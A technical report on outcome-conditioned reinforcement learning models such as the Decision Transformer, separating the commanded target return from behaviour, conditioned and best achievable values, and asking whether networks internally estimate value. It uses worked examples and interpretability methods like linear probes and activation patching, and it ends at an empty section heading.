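# Commanded target and estimated value in outcome-conditioned models

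## How outcome-conditioned models are trained and run

An outcome-conditioned model is a machine-learning model that predicts an agent's next action from the agent's situation and the outcome of the episode. It learns from recorded episodes whose outcomes are known. Later, a user enters the outcome they want, and the model produces the actions that tended to go with that outcome in the recordings. The outcome can be a score or a place to reach. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the same notation for both, $\pi_\theta(u \mid x, \omega)$, which is a rule for choosing action $u$ in state $x$, given outcome $\omega$. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021, and robotics groups were still building on the idea in late 2026.

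The number a user enters is a target rather than the model's own forecast, and it can be any number, including one that no agent could reach. It is distinct from the score the model will actually obtain and from any estimate of that score that the network may compute internally. To distinguish these quantities, we first need to know exactly what goes into the model and when.

### One recorded episode

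Outcome-conditioned models come from reinforcement learning, which describes behaviour in terms of states, actions and rewards. Suppose a warehouse robot passes through four rooms. At each step it is in a state (here, a room), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The rewards below come from an exercise in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with the warehouse added as a setting.

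| Step | State | Action | Reward | Sum of rewards from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room A | go east | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | Room B | go north | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | Room C | go east | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | Room D | deliver parcel | 4 | 4 |

The return is the sum of the rewards, which is 8 for this episode. The last column shows the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from the current step onward. It rises from 6 to 7 after step 2 because it no longer includes that step's reward of −1.

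A policy is a rule, often partly random, for choosing actions in states. The behaviour policy, written β, is the one that produced the recordings, whether it was a human operator, an older program or a mixture of several. Most reinforcement learning methods are designed to improve on such a policy by learning a value function, which predicts the expected return from a state, and then favouring actions that lead to high values. Outcome-conditioned models do not use a value function in this way.

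### Hindsight labelling

After an episode ends, hindsight labelling attaches to each step a record of what followed it. The second row of the table becomes a training example with the input "Room B, 6" and the correct answer "go north". The 6 is the return label, which is the return the robot actually went on to collect. The model is then trained by ordinary supervised learning, which adjusts its parameters until its predicted actions match the recorded ones. Bad episodes are also usable, because a clumsy action with a low label is an example of how low returns come about.

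Basing a whole learning method on such labels goes back to upside-down reinforcement learning, which Schmidhuber (2019) proposed in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. The method takes rewards as inputs, in the form of commands like "get so much reward within so much time", whereas conventional methods predict them. For any two past moments in a trial, one can write a command afterwards that the agent happened to fulfil between them, so a single trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples.

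Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a working algorithm and wrote down what the model should learn. With a finite set of recordings it is a ratio of counts:

$$B(a \mid s, d, h) = \frac{N^a(s,d,h)}{N(s,d,h)}$$

Here $N(s,d,h)$ counts the recorded segments that start in state $s$, last $h$ steps and collect a total reward of $d$, and $N^a(s,d,h)$ counts those whose first action was $a$. In the paper's four-state toy example, taking action $a_1$ from state $s_0$ gives a reward of 2 and leads to a further step with a reward of −1, while $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In the recordings, a return of 1 from $s_0$ therefore follows $a_2$ when the segment lasts one step and $a_1$ when it lasts two, because 2 − 1 = 1. When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of counts,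 and it also gives estimates for combinations that never occurred in the recordings.

The ideal output is therefore how often β took each action among the occasions that had this outcome. The input label is the total that one stretch earned, including the effects of good or bad luck. Srivastava and colleagues write that "the input to a behavior function is not an expected value".

The same method is also used outside robotics and games. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, groups Decision Transformers with goal-reaching methods and with the common practice of fine-tuning a language model on its own successful answers. All of them, in Russo's phrase, "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". When the outcome is either success or failure, the model is trained to match $P_\beta(A_t = a \mid S_t = s, \text{success})$, the share of each action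 among the successful recordings that passed through that state.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, carried this over to the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer processes a sequence of items called tokens. Chen and colleagues wrote each episode as a sequence with three tokens per step, in a fixed order:

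$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \; \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \; \ldots$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go. The warehouse episode reads: 8, Room A, go east, 6, Room B, go north, and so on. The return stands ahead of the action because a causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the action has to depend on the return.

Each token must first become a vector. A state may need its own network for this, for example if it is an image. The return is a single number, so a linear layer is enough. The layer multiplies the number by one learned vector and adds another, and a normalisation step follows. The network also adds an embedding of the timestep, which is the same for all three tokens of a step. Bista advises dividing returns by a constant before embedding them. If the constant is too small, the return token dominates the other tokens, and if it is too large, the return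 may have no effect on the model's output.

The input covers the last $K$ steps, hence $3K$ tokens; for most of their Atari games Chen and colleagues used $K = 30$. At each state token the network outputs a predicted action $\hat a_t$, and the loss compares it with the recorded one:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} \ell(\hat a_t, a_t)$$

The error $\ell$ is the squared difference for continuous actions, such as joint torques, and cross-entropy for discrete ones, such as button presses. The loss has no term for the return. Chen and colleagues found that also predicting states or returns brought no improvement, so the standard model predicts only actions. They also built a variant that outputs returns. If the standard network learns to estimate its future return, it does so only through training to predict actions.

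"Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" illustrates the appeal of the method with a path-finding problem on a graph, where the reward is −1 for every step not spent at the goal node. The model trains only on random walks, with no expert demonstrations. By then conditioning on the highest return it predicts is possible from each node, it pieces together shortest paths.

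The model does not have to be a transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a version by Emmons and colleagues that uses a small feed-forward network instead. The network receives only the current state and the desired return, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

### A fact in training, a demand at run time

At run time there is no return label, because the episode has not happened yet. The user picks a number instead, the commanded target $g$, and puts it where the label used to go. The model outputs an action, the environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the next step:

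$$\hat R_t = g - \sum_{i<t} r_i$$

Another of Bista's exercises starts from a target of 100. After rewards of 10, 5 and −2, the input becomes 90, then 85, then 87. Each update only subtracts the latest reward, without checking whether the new target is still attainable, so the input remains 87 even if the robot has just broken its gripper. Srivastava and colleagues encountered this problem in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Negative rewards pushed the desired return above anything the agent could achieve from any state, so they capped the desired return by hand.

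*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that users usually set the initial target return above the theoretical maximum to draw out the best behaviour in the data, but that a target far too high or too low hurts performance. Experiments are needed to determine how closely achieved returns follow the commanded target.

The same input therefore holds a fact about the recorded episode during training and a demand at run time. The training label is always true because it is computed from what happened, so the model has no chance to learn what to do with a false one. A high training label is also evidence that the episode went well from then on, perhaps because the state was promising, whereas a high command is evidence only of what the user requested.

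The Decision Transformer's context contains a series of returns-to-go. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that the difference between two successive entries is the reward received in between (8 − 6 = 2 in the first step of the warehouse episode). Thirty entries are therefore equivalent to the latest return-to-go plus 29 past rewards. Their redesign keeps returns out of the transformer and uses only the latest one to adjust the transformer's output, just before the action prediction. Designers can therefore choose where the command enters the network, and their choice determines which activations can contain a direct copy of the command.

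*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot arm controller on demonstrations that include fumbles and retries. A separate network compares camera frames 50 frames apart and labels each moment "+" if the task has moved forward and "−" otherwise. The controller learns to predict actions given the label. On the real robot, the labelling network is off and the controller receives "+" at every moment, even after it has dropped something. The "+" is then a fixed command and carries no information about how the attempt is going. The controller still achieved 90.0% success at stacking bowls over 30 trials, against 56.7% for the strongest comparable method.

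### When the outcome is a state to reach

The slot can hold a destination instead of a score. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, start from the observation that any trajectory is a successful demonstration of how to reach the states it did reach. They pair each moment $t$ of an episode with every later moment $t+h$, and each pair becomes one training example:

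$$(\text{state } s_t,\ \text{goal } s_{t+h},\ \text{steps left } h) \;\longmapsto\; \text{action } a_t$$

The recorded action $a_t$ is now the training label for the command "from $s_t$, be in $s_{t+h}$ after $h$ steps". The warehouse robot's visit to four rooms gives six such examples. For instance, going east from Room A is the label for reaching B in one step, C in two and D in three. The cycle of commanding goals, recording what happens, relabelling and retraining then repeats. Ghosh and colleagues credit the relabelling trick to Kaelbling's 1993 work. Hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method, later made the trick popular.

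Relabelling is legitimate because, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes, the commanded goal does not affect how the environment responds to an action. Room B lies east of Room A whatever the robot was trying to do. However, relabelling removes the record of failures. If the command was Room F and the robot ended up in D, the new label is D, and the training examples no longer show that the robot failed to reach F. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) treats this as the method's central limitation and adds negative examples to correct it. The omission matters for what such a model computes internally, because records of failed commands are the data from which a network could most directly learn how often it succeeds.

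### Reading and altering a network's activations

When a trained network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. The activations change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Any internal estimate of future return would have to be a pattern in the activations.

In a transformer, the usual place to look is the residual stream, which *Undercurrent* (2026) describes as a running sum that every block of the network adds to. Each token has its own stream, which begins as the token's embedding. In a Decision Transformer, the stream at a return token begins as the embedded return, so the command is present in the activations before the first layer runs. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, can then carry the command to the state token, where the network predicts the action.

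A linear probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activation vectors. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) applies a typical method to a robot policy. It runs recorded observations through the frozen policy, saves the activation vector $z$ at each layer, pairs each vector with the quantity of interest $y$, and fits weights so that $w^\top z + b$ comes close to $y$. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who collected activations while a language model processed true and false statements. With some preprocessing, their classifier used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to tell unambiguous truths from lies in a test set with 94% accuracy. A good score shows that the activations contain the information but, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains, not that the network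 uses it. A flexible enough probe may also compute the quantity itself from other information in the vector.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. In the example in *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in one run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in another. In a third run, it processes the Colosseum sentence again, with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation was sufficient to change the behaviour. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. The two inputs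 should differ in a controlled way, so that it is clear which difference the patch carried across. For a Decision Transformer, they could be the same history of states and actions with two different commands, 20 and 100.

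## The commanded target and the expected returns it can be confused with

A user can enter a target return of 10 into a model that was trained on recordings with an average return of 3 and will itself earn 2 on average. Each of these numbers could be taken for the model's "expected return", but a task with a single decision is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose each episode consists of a single choice between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 4. The gamble gives 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. The behaviour policy β picks each action half the time. Out of 1,000 recorded episodes, therefore, about 500 have the return label 4, about 100 have 10 and about 400 have 0.

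| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | In the example, under command 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return label | $R$ | the return a recorded episode obtained | 0, 4 or 10 |
| Commanded target | $g$ | the number the user enters | 10 |
| Behaviour value | $V^\beta(s)$ | expected return from state $s$ if β acts | 3 |
| Conditioned value | $V_g(s)$ | expected return from $s$ if the model acts under command $g$ | 2 |
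| Best achievable value | $V^*(s)$ | highest expected return from $s$ that any policy can reach | 4 |
| Achieved return | $R_{\text{run}}$ | the return of one actual run of the model | 0 or 10 |
| Internal estimate | $\hat v$ | a quantity in the activations that tracks an expected return | depends on the network |

### From a command to a value

The behaviour value is an ordinary average over the recordings:

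$$V^\beta(s) = \mathbb{E}_\beta[R \mid s] = 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3$$

The conditioned value depends on what the model does when it receives $g$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write down the policy that a perfectly trained model would follow, given unlimited data:

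$$\pi_g(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(R = g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(R = g \mid s)}$$

The formula multiplies how often β took an action by how much more common the label $g$ was after that action than overall. For command 10, the gamble gets probability 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1, so the model always gambles. The conditioned value is the average return of this policy, $V_g(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}[R \mid s]$. In longer episodes, $V_g$ includes the effect of subtracting each reward from the target.

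| Command | Share of recordings with that label | What the model does | Conditioned value | Chance that a run returns exactly the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | always gambles | 2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | always plays safe | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | undefined | between 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | always gambles | 2 | 0.2 |

Commanding 0, the worst outcome, produces the same behaviour as commanding 10, the best. Only gambles ever ended in either result, so the model gambles under both commands.

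No episode in the data returned 7, so for command 7 the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the conditioned policy can be ill-defined when the data contain no examples of the commanded return. A neural network will still produce an output, which depends on how it generalises from the labels in its training data. If the resulting policy gambles with probability $p$, its expected return is $4 - 2p$. Command 3 has the same problem because no episode returned 3, even though 3 is the behaviour value, the average return across episodes.

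The model's behavior also depends on whether the command asks for exactly a given return or for more than that return. Schmidhuber describes commands of the second kind, which train on every past stretch that exceeded the given return. Only winning gambles returned more than 7, so the command "more than 7" leads the model to gamble. "More than 3" covers all the safe episodes and the winning gambles, so the model would play safe five times out of six, with an expected return of about 3.67.

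The best achievable value depends on which policies are considered. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, take the maximum only over actions that the initial policy sometimes chose. If the example had a third action that always returned 9, and β never took it, the restricted maximum would still be 4. No command could make a perfectly trained model choose the third action, because the formula multiplies by β's probability of choosing it, which is zero.

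Commanding 10 gives an expected return of 2, compared with 3 under β. Russo proves that conditioning on success cannot reduce performance if the success label is faithful to the return, meaning that each episode counts as a success with a probability proportional to its return. In the example, safe episodes would succeed with probability 0.4 and gambles with probability 0.2 on average. A model conditioned on success would then play safe two-thirds of the time, for an expected return of 3.33. Brun and Sun study repeated rounds of collecting new data with the improved policy and conditioning again. Their formula gives 3.6 after the second round and 3.78 after the third, and they prove that the value converges to the restricted maximum, which is 4 here.

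The achieved return is the result of a single run. Under command 10, it is 10 in one run out of five and 0 otherwise, so it never equals the conditioned value of 2. One demonstration that reaches the target is therefore weak evidence of the conditioned value. The gamble has a standard deviation of 4, so even an average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.4.

The command and the conditioned value can differ even when the policy makes no bad choice. The simplest example in Brandfonbrener and colleagues has only one action, which gives a return of 1 with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise. When the command is 1, the expected return is still ε, and no other policy could do better. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), from Google Research, calls a policy "inconsistent" if its real returns differ widely from the return it is conditioned on.

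### When later choices matter

The safe-or-gamble example has only one decision. In a longer episode, the value of an action also depends on who makes the remaining choices. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-round game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds earn a reward of 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart earns 1 with probability 1/2. Everything else earns 0.

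Suppose the recordings come from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, they win only a quarter of the time, because two more diamonds have to follow. After a first heart, they win half the time. Two thirds of the winning episodes therefore begin with a heart, so a model commanded to win opens with a heart two thirds of the time. If it opens with a diamond, it plays only diamonds after that, because no other continuation led to a win.

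At the start, the behaviour value is 3/8, the conditioned value is 2/3 and the best achievable value is 1. After a first diamond, the behaviour value is 1/4 and the conditioned value is 1. The model picks its first move according to how the recorded players would have continued, although it would continue differently itself. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. Anyone who finds an estimate of future return inside a network therefore also has to establish whose future play it describes.

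### Observing a label and setting one

The statement "the model expects 10" can be true in one sense and false in another. Every recorded episode with the label 10 did return 10:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[R \mid s, \text{label} = 10] = 10$$

Imagine adding an output to the network and training it to predict the episode's return, with the return label still among the inputs. It could reach zero error by copying the label. At run time, under command 10, it would output 10. That is the right answer to a question about the recordings and a bad forecast of the run that is about to start. The correct forecast is

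$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, do(\text{label} = 10)] = 2$$

where the *do* marks a variable that someone sets from outside, as opposed to one that they observe.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the difference with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model trained on recordings of the expert, but not given the prize's location, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model then picks a box itself, still without the location, its chance of finding the prize is 1/2. But if it treats its own choice as evidence about the location, as it did the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which leaves the probabilities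 for the prize's location unchanged.

They extend the argument to goals and returns. Choosing a goal is also an action, so conditioning on the goal as if it had been observed adds false information about hidden facts. In the gamble, suppose a sealed card, drawn before the agent acts, determines whether the gamble will pay. If a recording has the label 10, the card was certainly a winner, but if a user types 10, the probability that the card is a winner is still 0.2. This is because the card and the action together produced the recorded label, while typing a number has no effect on the card.

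In the boxes example, the false information enters through the action, because the expert knew the location. In the gamble, β knew nothing about the card, and the false information enters through the label, which was computed after the card was revealed. Giving the model everything the recorded agent knew would therefore remove the delusion about the boxes but not the one about the gamble.

Russo makes a related distinction between the states that successful episodes passed through and the states that a model reaches by imitating them. Suppose the gambler enters a Win room or a Lose room and collects 10 or 0 on leaving. Every episode labelled 10 went through the Win room, but a model under command 10 enters it only 20% of the time and otherwise enters the Lose room. Successful episodes reflect both good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, and a policy that copies the actions "cannot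 re-create the luck". Russo measures the mismatch by dividing the rate at which successful episodes visit each state by the rate at which the model does, and taking the largest ratio, which is 1/0.2 = 5 here. The larger the ratio, the more a given amount of training error can reduce the model's success rate. The ratio is 1 when the environment is deterministic, as in Russo's example of text generation, where adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text.

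A command can also lose its support in the data partway through an episode, as happens in the Lose room. No reward has arrived yet, so the command is still 10, but no recorded episode in the Lose room had that label. Four times out of five, the model is in this situation after one step, which is like being given command 7.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an exact condition for a model to fulfil a command every time. The condition applies when the recordings support the command and the model has learned the conditional action probabilities perfectly. The model will then always fulfil the command if and only if knowing the label would not improve a prediction of what the environment does next, given the history and actions so far. Command 4 meets this condition because the safe action returns 4 whatever the label. Command 10 does not, because the label raises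 the probability of the Win room after a gamble from 0.2 to 1.

### When the target is a place

If the command is "be in the Win room", the target is a room and the corresponding estimate is the probability of arriving there. That probability is 0.1 under β and 0.2 under the conditioned policy, and 0.2 is the highest any policy can achieve. A commanded return and an expected return are both measured in points, so we can calculate the difference between them, which we can't do for a room and a probability.

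The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because a command for a return can be rewritten as a command to reach a state. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) add a running total of rewards to the state, so "get a return of 10" means "end in a state where the total is 10". They also make the command part of the state, so the value of a situation depends on the command. If value is the probability that the agent fulfils the command, the gamble has a value of 0.2 under command 10 and 0.8 under command 0, although its expected return is 2 in both cases. A network could represent either the expected return or this probability, and a researcher who looks only for expected returns may miss the probability.

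For goals that are states, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward that makes the value of an action the probability that the agent is at the goal at a random stopping time, where the probability of stopping after each step is $1 - \gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent certain to arrive in three steps and stay there has a value of 0.81. If it needs ten steps, the value is 0.39. The value therefore depends on both how likely the agent is to arrive and how soon.

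Eysenbach and colleagues train a network, called a critic, to tell states that really followed an action from states drawn at random. Its ideal output is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$f^*(s, a, s_g) = \log \frac{p(\text{goal } s_g \text{ later} \mid s, a)}{p(s_g)}$$

The denominator is how common the goal state is overall, so the critic's output rises and falls with the probability of reaching the goal but does not equal it. The paper also points out that the training data pools episodes collected under many different commands. The critic therefore estimates how likely the goal is under that mixture of behaviour, not under the policy commanded to reach this goal. In this report's terms, its output is closer to a behaviour value than to a conditioned value.

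*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) presents a robot model whose commands are sentences, which makes the difference in kind between a command and an estimate even plainer. The model learns to produce one vector for the current state and action and another for the instruction. Their inner product approximates, up to a constant, the logarithm of the discounted probability that the robot will complete the instruction. For a moment with $T - t$ steps left in an expert demonstration, *PRTS* approximates that probability as $\gamma^{T-t}$. This assumes that the demonstration succeeds, so the estimate reflects how much time remains more than how often the robot would fail. The model has this estimate because its designers added a training objective for it, and the standard Decision Transformer has no such objective.

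### What makes an activation pattern an estimate

An internal estimate $\hat v$ is a quantity one can compute from the activations by a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum. Three conditions distinguish it from other things the activations contain.

$\hat v$ has to track an expected return, so it should rise and fall with $V^\beta$, $V_g$ or another stated value as the situation changes. It can use a scale other than points, such as the critic's logarithm. It should also agree across situations that look different but are worth the same. Without this requirement, a pattern that only identifies the Win room would qualify, because that room happens to be worth 10.

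It has to vary when the command does not. The gamble with its two rooms makes this concrete:

| | Start | Win room | Lose room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-to-go input under command 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Behaviour value | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditioned value | 2 | 10 | 0 |

If the command is 10, a copy of it is 10 everywhere. A comparison needs to hold the current return-to-go fixed, not just the number the user first typed, because a pattern that tracks the return-to-go changes from step to step as rewards are subtracted, even though it is still a copy of the input.

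Changing the initial command also distinguishes the candidates. When the command drops from 10 to 4, a copy of it falls by 6, the behaviour value stays at 3, and the conditioned value rises from 2 to 4. When the command drops from 10 to 0, the conditioned value stays at 2.

Finally, later computation must be able to use the estimate. A Decision Transformer predicts each action at the state token, so an estimate that first forms at the following action token is too late to influence that action, though it could influence the next one. The definition doesn't require the network to actually use the estimate. Causal tests such as activation patching can investigate whether it does.

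## Whether learning to predict actions requires estimating value

A standard Decision Transformer is trained only to predict actions, so any internal estimate of value would be a by-product of that task. For any single command, perfect prediction requires only comparing the available actions, and the overall level of value cancels out.

### Deriving the ideal prediction

Consider the probability that β takes action $a$ in state $s$ and that the episode then has outcome $g$. We can factor it in two ways:

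$$P_\beta(a, g \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,P_\beta(g \mid s, a) = P_\beta(g \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s, g)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ is the conditioned policy of a perfectly trained model. Dividing by $P_\beta(g \mid s)$ gives Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

The denominator, $P_\beta(g \mid s)$, is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. A network with discrete actions does this scaling in its last step, the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores $\log \beta(a \mid s) + \log P_\beta(g \mid s, a) + c$ are correct for any $c$. When the outcome is success or failure, $P_\beta(\text{success} \mid s)$ is the behaviour value, and the network doesn't need to compute it.

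In the earlier example, the safe action and the gamble succeed with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 if the success label is faithful to the return. If a second state offers the same choice at a tenth of the stakes, the probabilities there are 0.04 and 0.02. In both states, β picks each action half the time.

| | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability of the safe action | 0.4 | 0.04 |
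| Success probability of the gamble | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Behaviour value | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Policy under "succeed" (safe, gamble) | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Policy under "fail" (safe, gamble) | 3/7, 4/7 | 48/97, 49/97 |

A model that receives only the command "succeed" can map both states to the same activations and still reach the lowest possible loss. A probe on those activations would not detect the tenfold difference in value between the states.

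When the command is a return, the formula contains the likelihood of that return, not an average. Brandfonbrener and colleagues connect the formula to distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the distribution of returns that can follow an action. For a command of 10, the model has to compare how often a return of 10 follows each action. It doesn't matter how the remaining episodes divide between returns of 0 and 4.

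These likelihoods are also conditional on β making all the later choices, so even if a network computed them while choosing an action, they would describe β's likely outcomes rather than the model's own.

### Improving a policy without computing values

Russo rewrites the formula for success in terms of the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the probability of success after action $a$ and $V(s)$ is the behaviour value:

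$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

Only the ratio of advantage to value matters. For the safe action, this ratio is one third at both high stakes (0.1/0.3) and low stakes (0.01/0.03).

From this, Russo proves that success conditioning is the exact solution to a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods, a family that includes the widely used algorithm PPO, look for the policy that most improves on the current one without moving further from it than a set limit. They approximate the improvement by adding up the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits. In success conditioning, the measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence,

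$$\chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi_+(a \mid s) - \beta(a \mid s))^2}{\beta(a \mid s)},$$

which is large when the new policy favours actions that β rarely took. In ordinary trust-region methods an engineer picks the limit. Here the data fix it, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence: the standard deviation of $Q(s,a)$ over β's choices, divided by its mean, and squared. At every state,

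$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_+}[A(s,a)]}{V(s)} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \beta) = \text{action-influence}$$

In the example, the standard deviation is a third of the mean at either level of stakes, so all three quantities are 1/9. The success rate rises by a ninth, from 0.3 to 0.333 or from 0.03 to 0.0333. Engineers can estimate this relative improvement from the two policies' action probabilities, without new runs or a value function, but they can't tell from those probabilities whether the success rate started at 0.3 or 0.03.

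The model doesn't need to compute advantages to end up with the policy that a calculation with advantages would recommend. Actions that lead to success more often make up a larger share of the successful recordings, and the model copies those shares.

We can also use the identity to measure how much the outcome matters for predicting actions. In Russo's example, one slot-machine arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505, and β pulls each half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of pulling them to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, or 1% of the way to the best possible rate. The action-influence is 0.0001. A network that ignored the command would have a cross-entropy loss of about 0.69315 instead of 0.69310, so using information about success barely reduces the loss. If a robot will succeed whatever it does next, the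 value is 1 and the action-influence is zero. A probe for value should work well in such a state if the network tracks value, but tracking it there doesn't reduce the loss.

### Recovering the value from several commands

The value cancels for each command separately, but the policies under "fail" in the table do differ between high and low stakes. Someone who has the policies for both commands, and who also knows β, can work back to the value. Every recorded episode either succeeded or failed, so β is a weighted average of the two policies, and the weight on success is the behaviour value $p$:

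$$\beta(a \mid s) = p\,\pi(a \mid s, \text{succeed}) + (1-p)\,\pi(a \mid s, \text{fail})$$

Now pick one action and divide its probability under each command by its probability under β. Call the results $r_1$ for "succeed" and $r_0$ for "fail". Then $1 = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$, and

$$p = \frac{1 - r_0}{r_1 - r_0}$$

For the safe action at high stakes, $r_1 = 4/3$ and $r_0 = 6/7$, which gives $p = (1/7)/(10/21) = 0.3$. At low stakes, $r_1$ is again 4/3 but $r_0 = 96/97$, which gives $p = (1/97)/(100/291) = 0.03$.

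The calculation requires that $r_1$ differ from $r_0$. If they are equal, both are 1, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happens for every action when all actions succeed equally often, because the model then behaves like β under either command, whether the success rate is 0.9 or 0.1. A small difference between $r_1$ and $r_0$ also makes the recovered value sensitive to errors in the network's output. At low stakes, the correct probability of playing safe under "fail" is 0.495. If the network outputs 0.49 instead, an error of half a percentage point, the recovered value almost doubles, from 0.03 to 0.057.

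Knowing β also matters, because the two high-stakes policies would be equally consistent with a value of 0.5 if β had played safe 55% of the time. With more than two possible outcomes, even β and the policies for every command may not be enough to determine the value. The original gamble has the return labels 0, 4 and 10, and the model gambles under both 0 and 10. One can infer from its behaviour that half the recordings have the label 4, but not how the other half splits between 0 and 10. The behaviour value, which is actually 3, could therefore be anywhere between 2 and 7.

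So a network's behaviour across commands can imply a value that the network never computes. It produces the policy for "succeed" in one forward pass and the policy for "fail" in another. An observer can calculate $p$ from how the two policies relate to β, but neither pass's activations have to contain it. Training on both commands does make a difference, because the network must then distinguish the high-stakes and low-stakes states under "fail", though this requires less than representing 0.3 and 0.03.

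### What many goals reveal about the environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea on a larger scale. Its theorem covers agents that receive a goal and achieve it nearly as often as the best possible agent would. The goals can be sequences of subgoals, such as visiting one state and then another. If an agent is competent at a wide enough range of these goals, its choices are enough to estimate the environment's transition probabilities, the probability of each next state after each action.

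Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with an unknown probability $P$. An experimenter gives it an either-or goal: turn left first and then see the door open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or turn right first and then see it open more than 60 times. A competent robot's first turn shows which alternative is more likely. The experimenter repeats this with other thresholds, and if the robot's choice switches at around 70, then $P$ is about 0.7. Richens and colleagues bound the error of the estimate $\hat P$:

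$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best agent. With $P = 0.7$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from agents that can only handle goals one step ahead.

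The original proof assumes an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, but outcome-conditioned models usually choose at random with learned probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the environment's state.

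The transition probabilities and a goal are enough to calculate the highest achievable chance of reaching that goal, so the behaviour of a sufficiently general agent also determines the best achievable values. But the extraction only compares the agent's choices across many goals, and it does not show where in the network a value or a transition probability would be. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not establish that an agent uses the model for planning. The theorem also does not cover a Decision Transformer that learned a single game with a single score, because it never had to handle the range of goals the proof relies on.

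### Information for acting and information for evaluating

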